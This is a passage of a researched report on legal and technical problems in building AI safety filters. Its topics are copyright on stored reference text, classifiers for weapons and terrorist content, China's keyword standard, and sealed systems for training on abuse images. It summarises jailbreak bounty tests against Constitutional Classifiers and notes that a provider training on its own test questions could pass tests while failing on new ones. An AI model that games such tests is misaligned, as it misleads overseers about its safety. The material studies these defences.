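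The filter may have needed copies of its own. Neither side had "directly" raised any copies "that might have been used for the filtering software", and the judge expressly left that question open. The ruling on the library still offers some guidance. Anthropic had kept pirated books as a general resource for future uses, and the possibility that some of those uses would be lawful did not excuse the piracy. A company that wants to rely on *iParadigms* would be much safer buying the books. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files.

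A filter can also help a company defend its training. In a 2025 pre-publication report, the US Copyright Office wrote that copying whole works may count less against a developer if there are "effective limits on the trained model's ability to output protected material". It compared this with Google Books, which copied whole books but showed users only snippets. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* notes that the Office considered fair use highly dependent on the facts. Courts do not have to follow the report, and having a reason to build a filter does not give a company permission to keep books for it. Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that, as of November 2026, American courts had still not settled whether training itself is fair use.

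Copyright owners often have good reason to cooperate. Record labels and film studios supply reference files to YouTube so that its Content ID system can find copies of their work. In January 2025, a court approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised music publishers that it would maintain its safeguards against reciting lyrics. The agreement also let the publishers notify Anthropic when the safeguards failed. A similar agreement could include a licence to store the lyrics. Such licences would be harder to arrange for the millions of books and web pages whose owners are small, unknown or dead.

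### Text mining and memorisation in Europe

The EU has no general fair-use doctrine, so a company has to find a specific exception. The 2019 copyright directive has two for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries. Article 4 covers anyone with lawful access to a work, including companies. Copyright owners can opt out of Article 4 but not Article 3.

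Comparing an answer with a stored lyric is automated analysis that generates information about whether the two match, so a company could argue that its filter is a form of mining. But Article 4 lets the company keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and a filter runs for as long as the chatbot does. A court might decide that a permanent blocklist is no longer mining in any ordinary sense.

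A publisher that opts out because it does not want a chatbot to use its lyrics also withdraws the permission a company would need to copy those lyrics into a filter. Companies therefore have the least right to store the work of the owners most worried about chatbots, even to protect it. A company can ask these owners for permission, but they may prefer to ask for money or for a model that was never trained on the lyrics.

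Storing fingerprints (hashes) of protected text instead of the text itself partly avoids the problem. EU law exempts some temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic value. A company could fetch a lyric, compute its hashes, delete the lyric automatically, and argue that the hashes are not a copy of anything creative. Storing short runs of text is riskier, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article can be protected if it expresses the author's own creativity.

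Developers of general-purpose models who sign the copyright chapter of the EU AI Act's code of practice also promise proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. The code is voluntary and cannot create an exception to copyright, so a signatory that chooses a matching filter still needs a lawful way to hold the reference text.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had repeated the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, a Munich court held that the model itself contained the lyrics and that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the mining exception did not apply because the memorised lyrics no longer served any analysis and remained in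 the model as copies. According to De Bandt, the court also held that the exceptions for research and for trivial, incidental copies did not apply.

If the Munich court is right, an output filter cannot remedy the infringement, because the lyrics in the model are unlawful even if no user ever sees them. Yet companies will probably need filters to comply, since the court made providers responsible for preventing further infringements, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters as one way to do so. The court's reasoning also implies that a filter's readable store of lyrics needs its own exception, even if the lyrics never leave the company's servers. But a company can argue that this store, unlike the memorised lyrics, is still used for analysis every time the filter checks an output.

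OpenAI said it would appeal, and scholars disagree about the ruling. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets it as confirming that the exception covers training if the model memorises nothing. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* questions whether numbers in a neural network that nobody can perceive as lyrics should count as a reproduction. If they should not, a Bloom filter ought not to count as one either.

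The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. According to Conventus Law, the court again treated memorisation as reproduction, this time of six compositions. It also applied American law to training done in the United States, and rejected fair use. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. American courts do not have to follow the German court's view of fair use, but a company that sells a model in both countries can no longer assume that only American judges will rule on its American training.

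The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI. In its first case on the subject, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over news articles that the chatbot Gemini had used in its answers. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court before it decides, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised that the questions about training are inadmissible because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on such hypothetical questions were provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

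The Advocate General considered that training usually falls within the text and data mining exception (Cornelißen 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The developer must have lawful access, which rules out obvious pirate sites, and must respect opt-outs. If the Court adopts this broad view, companies will find it easier to argue that a filter qualifies. The Court often follows such opinions but does not have to, and it was still deliberating after this one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

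The rest of the opinion gives companies a stronger reason to check their outputs. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for answers that reproduce too much of an article's wording if such use is part of its business model, or if it fails to take the precautions expected of a careful operator. Cornelißen notes that the opinion does not specify those precautions, and suggests comparing the answer with the original. That is easy when a chatbot looks up an article to answer a question, since the software already has the article and can delete it after the comparison. The company needs a permanent store of originals only to check for text that the model has memorised, because it does not know in advance which work the model will repeat.

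British law is more restrictive for commercial developers. Its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a university could use it to study memorisation, but a chatbot company would have to get a licence or rely on the exception for temporary copies.

### Digital locks and opt-out signals

Breaking a digital lock to copy a work can be illegal even if the copying itself is lawful. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to protected works, such as the encryption on an e-book. A company that bought an e-book and removed its encryption to build a filter could violate this rule even if the filter itself was fair use.

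Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. One lets university researchers break digital locks to assemble collections for text mining. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the researchers must have obtained the works legally and must keep them secure. A university laboratory could use this exemption to study how much of a novel a model has memorised, but a company could not use it to run a commercial filter.

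In 2024, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption that would let people bypass a model's safeguards to test whether it was trustworthy. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the request was denied. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), its recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' main difficulties, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing an account. But the refusal left researchers unsure whether getting a chatbot to reproduce a novel, as a test of its filter, could count as breaking a digital lock under Section 1201.

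The next round has begun, and the US Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The text-mining exemption should therefore survive. The Office has sorted requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Any new exemption would not take effect until October 2027.

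Website owners mostly opt out through robots.txt, a file they use to ask automated crawlers to stay away from all or part of a site. The standard has no field for the purpose of a visit, so owners cannot use it to exempt safety uses. They can only set different rules for crawlers by name. Google, for example, lets owners block "Google-Extended" to keep their pages out of Gemini's training without removing them from its search engine. If a publisher blocks every crawler an AI company runs, the company cannot collect the publisher's pages even for a filter without ignoring the request.

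Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to honour a new joint signal in robots.txt that covers only AI training. Computing hashes for an exact-match filter is not training in the usual sense, so such a filter would probably fall outside the signal. A classifier that recognises a novelist's style has to be trained, so it would be much harder to exempt. Publishers could resolve the matter themselves if the standard let them separately allow copying done only to block copies.

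## How are filters for weapons and terrorist content trained?

In most countries, a company can legally use a language model to write thousands of questions about building weapons, then train a filter on them. It could not do the same with images of child abuse, which are illegal in Britain, for example, even when they are computer-generated. Developers of weapons filters therefore depend less on legal exemptions and more on experts who can identify the dangerous questions. Some of those experts work for governments and cannot share everything they know.

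### Nuclear secrets

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. (Confusingly, the Act calls this information "Restricted Data".) This includes information that someone works out from published physics. How far the government can enforce the rule against private citizens is uncertain. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The Act's most serious penalties apply only to people who intend to harm the United States or help another country, or who have reason to believe the information will be used that way, so they would rarely apply to a safety team.

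A company that wants to filter nuclear questions can't look up what is secret, and a thorough set of examples might itself contain secrets. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it, and kept other information secret.

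Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA could not share classified material for testing, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated more like them, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

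The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. For these figures to be consistent, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. The test therefore gives little support to Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate teaching or research. Anthropic also does not say whether it had already used the test prompts to refine the classifier.

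The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic ones do not capture well, but it did not publish an error rate for real conversations.

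Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has called Anthropic's promise "security theater". Khlaaf argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a good argument against treating the classifier as a way to protect secrets, but it may still be worth detecting someone who keeps asking about nuclear weapons, even if Claude's answers are useless to them. Public facts can also become more dangerous when a capable model combines them. Outsiders can't determine how much Claude could help a weapons programme, because judging its answers requires knowledge that the NNSA keeps secret.

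Anthropic also depends on the NNSA's continued cooperation. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic can run the existing classifier without the agency, but it would have no official check on a new version and might not learn that the list of indicators had gone out of date.

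### Training examples from a written list

Anthropic has published more about how it makes the training data for chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a chatbot may and may not discuss. Their chemical-weapons example permits discussion of high-school chemistry and common medications, but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals. Listing permitted topics is meant to stop the classifier from blocking chemistry in general.

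A language model without the usual safety training then writes questions on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes refusals. Software translates and rephrases the examples to make them more varied, and a model adds simulated attacks. The researchers also include ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors instead of users. They train one classifier on the questions and another on the answers. The second updates its score as the chatbot writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

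This method avoids collecting dangerous documents, but the company ends up with a large store of dangerous text written by its own model. It must protect that store from theft. Some of the text about nuclear weapons could conceivably be secret under the Atomic Energy Act, though no court appears to have ruled on whether a model's output can be.

Smaller developers also use this approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a downloadable classifier whose developers wrote 29 policies on harmful content, including one on terrorism and extremism, and 17 more covering only harmless content. They divided the policies into 2,940 subcategories to guide the training examples.

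Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to make it answer ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of new attacks in a test, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

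*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses the same kind of synthetic data and judges each answer together with the question. A classifier that needs very little computing reads the chatbot's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger one for a closer check. The researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their updated copy of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the improvement. Its clearer advantage is that it needs only about 3.5% of the computing that the updated copy did.

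Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as one that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, they would have expected to find three or four in the new system, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The new system is probably harder to defeat, but the test doesn't prove it. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the reward programme had managed that against an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

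More synthetic text may not help filters much. Cunningham and colleagues trained the classifier that needed the least compute on about a quarter of the available examples and found that adding more did not improve it. They suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve it, which is one reason AI companies want to keep flagged conversations even after users opt out of training.

The written list also limits what the filter can learn. If the people who write it don't know that a topic is dangerous, the model will not write examples about it, and testers probably won't ask about it either. If they make the list too broad, scientists lose access to ordinary help. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused a less capable model to answer instead.

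### Dangerous biological data

Developers can train a chatbot's filter on written questions, but companies that sell made-to-order DNA also have to recognise dangerous genetic sequences. The developers of their screening software need those sequences, or data computed from them. Many of the sequences are in public databases, and no general law stops a developer from downloading them.

Some biologists want to restrict the most dangerous data. In 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent the misuse of biological AI, after a conference marking 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most data would stay open, with stricter access for data that could help a model predict what makes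 a virus more dangerous.

A separate proposal, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), would restrict access to the AI tools instead of the data, with user checks based on each tool's risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the two approaches and describes them as complementary.

Both proposals rely on vetting people, so a developer of screening software would probably have to qualify like any other legitimate user, without an automatic exemption. Jaspreet Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, similarly argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post the data where people can download it anonymously. Vetting would stop someone from getting the data merely by claiming to build a filter, but it could also shut out a small company that has no university or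 government agency to vouch for it.

A version of this system already exists. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers published a study of gaps in DNA-screening software but held back the riskiest details. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit based in Geneva, decides who can see them and applies stricter checks to requests for the more dangerous files. Makers of screening software are obvious applicants because they have to close the gaps.

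For now, developers of biological AI mostly have to guess which data is dangerous. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance, so some developers voluntarily leave viral data out of training. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further on the missing data if that data is still online. New tiers would mainly affect data not yet produced, because public data cannot be recalled.

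*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that the data levels could slow the response to an outbreak. Restrictions could also delay developers of screening software, who need a new virus's sequence to recognise an order for it. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to reassess restrictions regularly, but even a monthly review could be too slow in a fast-moving epidemic.

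### Terrorist manuals and propaganda

In Britain, developers who write their own training examples may still break the law. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A 2019 amendment, reproduced by Better Regulation, added viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Because making a record is enough, a developer who had a model write a realistic attack manual could commit the same offence as one who downloaded a real manual. The Court of Appeal held in 2008 that a document must offer practical help, not just encouragement, so most propaganda falls outside section 58.

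People have a defence if they had a reasonable excuse, which the Act expressly says includes academic research and journalism. A university team training a filter fits the research category well. A company's engineers fit neither category, but the list of excuses is open-ended, and wanting to block attack manuals is a strong one.

The burden of proof is also much lighter than for abuse images, where the accused must prove that making the image was necessary. Under section 58, the accused only has to produce some evidence of an excuse, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, according to a judgment published by BAILII. The judge must let the jury decide on the excuse unless no jury could find it reasonable, according to LCCSA's case note *R v AY (2010)*.

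Leaving the decision to a jury makes it hard for developers to know in advance what is lawful. *(Un)reasonable excuses*, a law article, argues that such a broad offence needs a broader defence, based on types of conduct instead of the facts of each case. Courts could then recognise filter development as a lawful type of conduct. The problem rarely arises in the United States, where possessing terrorist propaganda or manuals is usually legal.

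Platforms also share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash and a label to a common database. Other members can check their uploads against the hash and decide under their own rules whether to remove a match.

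As with hash lists of abuse images, nobody can train a classifier on the database. Unlike with those lists, the companies' own staff decide what belongs in the database, so one company's mistake can spread to the others. Outsiders cannot tell from a hash what it represents.

A platform can train a classifier on material it has removed from its own service. A 2021 EU regulation requires platforms to keep removed terrorist content for six months for use in appeals and in preventing or investigating terrorist offences. It is debatable whether this covers training, as it is with the American rule on preserving reported abuse images. Six months is also short for a team that wants to retrain its classifier later.

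Researchers without a platform can turn to archives such as Jihadology, a collection of jihadist material run by the scholar Aaron Zelin. Since 2019, it has restricted its most sensitive files to visitors who register with an email address from a university, government, news organisation or humanitarian group. The address confirms a visitor's affiliation but not what they plan to do with the files, so a doctoral student could get in easily while a start-up building a filter might not qualify.

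### China's keyword lists

Chinese regulators expect AI companies to keep lists of forbidden content. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It tells providers to check users' input with keywords, classifiers and other methods. An appendix describes the collections they should have:

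| Collection | Minimum size | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden keywords | 10,000 | Weekly |
| Questions that test for unsafe answers | 2,000 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly |

These sizes are not formally binding, because the appendix is marked "for reference" and the standard is only a recommended one. An earlier version of the requirements, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, included the keyword library and test questions in the main text. But the standard supports the process by which providers register their services with the authorities, so a company that ignored the appendix would be taking a commercial risk.

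A developer in Britain may need a legal excuse for holding an attack manual. Chinese providers may instead have to explain why they don't have a list of terrorist keywords, and the Chinese lists also cover much more than terrorism, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". Developers can use the same technique to filter weapons content or political criticism, so whoever writes the list has a great deal of power over what people can discuss.

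The questions a model should answer are useful for checking whether it blocks too much. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health. However, the standard calls for only 20 questions on each subject, so a model that answered all 20 could still wrongly refuse up to about 14% of similar questions.

The standard also suggests using the bank of test questions to "optimize the model" and then testing it again. If a provider trained on the 2,000 questions later used in the test, the model could learn those answers and pass but still fail on new questions. Monthly updates would reduce this problem only if the provider kept the new questions out of training until after the test.

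## Which safeguards keep exempt data to its purpose?

A Chinese provider that trains on its own test questions is misusing data it lawfully holds, and the standard does not physically prevent this. Other restricted data carries the same risk. Once a developer has a copy of abuse images, a law restricting their use to building a filter works only if the developer obeys it or someone notices a breach. Holders of such data therefore often refuse to give out copies, and instead keep the data on their own computers and let outsiders send software to it.

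### Who may enter

Access to abuse images usually depends on a person's employer. In *Position*, written from a mainly American perspective, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain that police and hotlines may train models on them, and that a hotline can give another organisation secure access for a limited purpose. The British testing scheme will instead rely on ministers to authorise each tester.

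Kale and colleagues add that companies may sometimes extract embeddings from abuse images found on their own platforms and train detectors on the embeddings. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a network uses to describe a picture. The federal statutes don't mention training, so this practice rests on much the same uncertain argument as training on the images themselves.

Custodians can easily check where someone works, but that is little evidence of how the person will use the data. They therefore also need to control what people do with the data after getting access.

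### Inside Australia's Data Airlock

The Data Airlock lets outside developers train models on abuse images held by the Australian Federal Police without seeing them. The police built it with Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and Monash University hosts it. Monash University's *Over-exposed* (2019), which announced the joint police and university laboratory, said the Data Airlock would serve researchers around the world. The laboratory had AU$2.5 million in funding, according to OpenGov Asia (2019).

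Rolan, Dalins and Wilson (2022), in *The Data Airlock*, describe the first version. It has a public website, a powerful server that runs the developers' software, and an encrypted store for the images. Police staff load the images into the store in person. A job then goes through these steps:

1. The developer uploads Python code for the model, including instructions for preparing the data and training on it.
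2. A police data scientist reads the code, looking for anything that could carry images out, deliberately or by accident.
3. The police data scientist signs a hash of the approved code on a separate computer. If anyone changes the code afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
4. The server checks the signature, creates a temporary sealed workspace and connects it to the images with credentials that work only once.
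5. The code runs, and the developer cannot interact with it.
6. The server disconnects the images and destroys the workspace.
7. Police staff examine the trained model, logs and other results for leaked data, and release what passes.

This makes debugging slow. A developer who mistypes a file name has to correct the code, submit it again and wait for another review. Police staff did all the reviews by hand, and the server ran only one job at a time.

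Mistakes in the data are harder to fix than mistakes in the code. A developer who cannot see the images won't notice that someone mislabelled a batch or that the software cropped out faces while resizing. Rolan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend a formal way for developers to report anomalies, but a police expert would still have to look at the images.

The main evidence of use comes from Rolan and colleagues, who built the system. They report that outside researchers used it to develop and improve classifiers of abuse images without seeing the images. The labels came from earlier criminal investigations, so nobody had to view the collection again to label it. But the paper gives no accuracy figures, number of jobs or waiting times. The outside researchers were also trusted partners building models only for the police. Their experience shows that the design can work for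 one team, but not that it can work as the worldwide service announced in 2019.

In 2022 the team was working on a second version for several institutions. Custodians would approve standard jobs in advance, and researchers could run them on collections held in different places. This could let outsiders compare detectors on the same restricted images, which researchers can rarely do now.

Homomorphic encryption might eventually reduce the need for manual review. It lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so the server would never have a readable image. Rolan and colleagues considered it too slow and too limited for their purpose, and noted that most research applied it to running a finished model rather than training one.

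### Unrecognisable images and hotline servers

Prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to use the extra computing power of Microsoft's data centres. Under their system, software in the police's own data centres first "deconstructs" each image so that a person can no longer recognise anything in it. The transformed image can then go to Microsoft's cloud, where a classifier sorts it as abuse of a child, abuse of a teenager, lawful adult pornography or something else.

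Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence to make great strides in the fight against child pornography* (2021) announced the end of the research project in May 2021. Microsoft reported that the classifier put 92% of test images in the right category, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of images. Investigators can correct the classifier's mistakes, and the system retrains on their corrections. In its *Stellungnahme zu der Anhörung von Sachverständigen des Rechtsausschusses am 18. Januar 2023*, ZAC NRW, the prosecutors' cybercrime unit, told the state parliament that the network was nearly as accurate as a person and that a working version was close to completion.

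Microsoft calls the transformation irreversible, but software can sometimes recover an image that people cannot recognise. The transformed image has to retain enough information for a classifier to tell a teenager from an adult, and another program might use that information to reconstruct a rough picture.

Similar assurances about perceptual hashes turned out to be too strong. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes attacks that recover information about pictures from their hashes, including PhotoDNA hashes. The researchers used only a public dataset and did not publish their code. They told NCMEC that their results contradicted its statements about the privacy of people who submit hashes to its removal service. A hash is usually much smaller than the data a classifier needs, so the German transformation should be tested in a similar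 way before anyone relies on it.

Reversibility could also affect whether the transformed files are legal to hold. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Justice Department's guidance treats data that can be converted into an abuse image as an abuse image. If software could reverse the transformation, an American company holding the transformed files might be storing contraband.

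Gutfeter and colleagues avoided these problems by training on unaltered images inside the Polish hotline, so their classifier could learn from every detail. The hotline's experts also labelled the images for the project, while the Airlock team had to accept labels from old cases. But this arrangement requires a hotline that has its own computers and experts and agrees to take part.

### What a trained classifier can reveal

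Even if the images never leave the building, the classifier trained on them may still contain traces of them when it is released. Reviewers can't check for those traces by reading through the millions of numbers in a neural network. Checking is easier in medical research. The Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025) describes an unrelated system with a similar name, in which researchers run jobs on health records and reviewers check the results before release. Those results are tables and charts, so a reviewer can see whether a number is small enough to identify a patient.

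Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. An offender who had a certain picture could use this technique to learn whether the police had the picture too.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested a strong version of this attack. They trained many similar networks, some with a given picture and some without it, and compared how confidently each classified that picture. On a standard dataset with ten categories, the attack identified 8.4% of the training pictures while mistaking 0.1% of the others for training pictures. With 100 categories, it identified 27.6%. A detector with only two or three categories may leak less, but developers would have to test it.

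Model inversion is an attempt to reconstruct training data from a model. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, using only a person's name and the model's confidence scores. Each category in that model was a single person, but an abuse detector's categories cover thousands of children, so the same attack would probably produce a blurred mixture.

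Someone who has the whole model can recover more of its training data. In 2022 Niv Haim and colleagues reconstructed training images from the parameters of small two-category classifiers trained on about 500 images. Larger networks trained on more data are probably harder to attack this way. Image generators also seldom reproduce their training data closely. Mai and colleagues cite a study that checked 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and found only 109 near-copies.

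A developer can reduce both risks by keeping the classifier on its own servers and returning only a yes or no. That would not suit a platform that has to scan images on its own systems.

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. In each round of training, the software caps the change that each image can make to the network, then adds random noise. Let *M* be the training method, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one image. For every set *S* of possible models, the method guarantees that

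Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The share of training pictures that a membership attack correctly identifies is at most exp(ε) times the share of outside pictures it wrongly identifies, plus δ. If ε is 1 and the attack wrongly identifies 0.1% of outside pictures, it can find only about 0.27% of the training pictures. If ε is 8, exp(ε) is nearly 3,000, so the formula guarantees almost nothing at that error rate, although the noise may still help in practice.

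The noise makes the classifier less accurate. Soham De and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network trained with ε of 8 reached 81.4% on the ten-category dataset, compared with about 95% for similar networks trained without added noise. The loss was much smaller when they started with a network already trained on other pictures. A developer could do the same by starting with lawful photographs and adding noise only while training on abuse images. But Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples, which in the Polish collection would mean boys.

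The guarantee is also weaker for children who appear in many pictures. If ε is 1 for each image, it can be as high as 50 for a child with 50 images. Developers could cap the combined effect of each child's pictures, but they would have to know which pictures show the same child.

Differential privacy can also hide misuse. An auditor who suspected a company of training another product on exempt images could try membership inference on that product, but the noise added for privacy would hinder the auditor as much as it hinders an attacker. Mai and colleagues already consider membership inference too inconsistent for legal enforcement, where false accusations must be very rare. They report better results on small models retrained on a few images.

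### How long the data stay, and who checks

Deleting the images after training prevents theft and reuse but also makes it impossible to repeat tests with them. The trained classifier remains, so regulators sometimes order companies to delete models too. A sealed system avoids part of this problem because the developer loses access when the job ends, while the police keep the images as evidence. The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the U.S. Senate passed, would require police to keep evidence at least until the deadline for prosecution or the end of any sentence, unless another rule set a different period.

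The table compares the conditions attached to eight carve-outs. "Not stated" means the carve-out itself has no such condition, though another law may impose one.

| Carve-out | Named users | Named purpose | Bar on other uses | Secure environment | Deletion date | Independent audit | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK crime-prevention defence (section 1B) | No, anyone may plead it | Preventing, detecting or investigating crime; criminal proceedings | Implied | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Prosecution |
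| UK testing defence (not yet operating) | Testers that ministers authorise | Testing whether technology can create prohibited material | Implied | Left to ministers | Left to ministers | Not stated | Possible fine; loss of authorisation |
| US platforms storing reported images | Platforms that report | Preserving reports; reducing child exploitation | Unrelated uses lose the shield | Yes | None, but police can request destruction | Not stated | Loss of the shield |
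| US vendors working for NCMEC | Vendors NCMEC designates | Supporting NCMEC's duties | Unrelated uses lose the shield | Yes | Not stated | Yearly, on security | Loss of the shield |
| US Safe Cloud Storage Act (not yet law) | Cloud companies that police hire | Storing and processing evidence | Yes | Yes | None, only minimum periods | Yearly, on security | Loss of the shield |
| German exemption (section 184b) | People with an official or professional duty | Carrying out that duty | Yes, "solely" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Prosecution |
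| EU exception for scanning messages | Email and messaging services | Detecting child sexual abuse | Yes | Yes | 12 months at most | Not stated | Privacy-law fines |
| EU permission to correct bias | Developers and users of AI | Finding and correcting bias | Yes | Yes | When the bias is corrected or retention ends | Not stated | Privacy-law fines |

Only the two EU rules set a deadline for deletion, and only two American ones require an independent audit. Those audits cover security, not how a company uses the images.

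Airlock staff check each job before it runs, so they have a better chance of stopping misuse than someone who visits once a year. But they work for the police, and the published design includes no outside body to check what the police do with their own images. The British scheme could have a similar weakness, since the UK Government expects testers' fees to fund monitoring by the ministers who authorised the testers.

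A sealed system also controls the data better than it controls how the finished tool is used. OpenGov Asia reported that the Australian software, which began with child exploitation cases, would later cover terrorism cases. Police could extend it this way without removing any images from the store.

### Who bears the burden

A large platform can spread the cost of encryption, audits and vetted staff across many products, while a university team would have to pay for much the same protections to write one paper. The Airlock helps small teams by moving most of these costs to the police, but the police then decide which teams to accept. The police may also have few resources to spare, since Kale and colleagues point out that forces may lack the budget or expertise to train detectors themselves.

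Independent critics are in the weakest position, because the people whose detector they want to test would also review the results before release. Custodians could make this fairer by promising to withhold results only if releasing them would leak data, and to explain each refusal in writing. Kale and colleagues also note that even organisations with access to abuse images have no public benchmark for comparing detectors.

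The work also harms the people who have to look at the images. CSIRO's Data61 reports higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among Australian officers who identify such content (*AFP using AI innovation to protect investigators from abhorrent material*). Kale and colleagues cite similar evidence of harm to content moderators and data labellers. Some companies' review tools blur images to reduce the shock. Researchers need those companies' cooperation to find out how well blurring works, and the companies may have little reason to give it.

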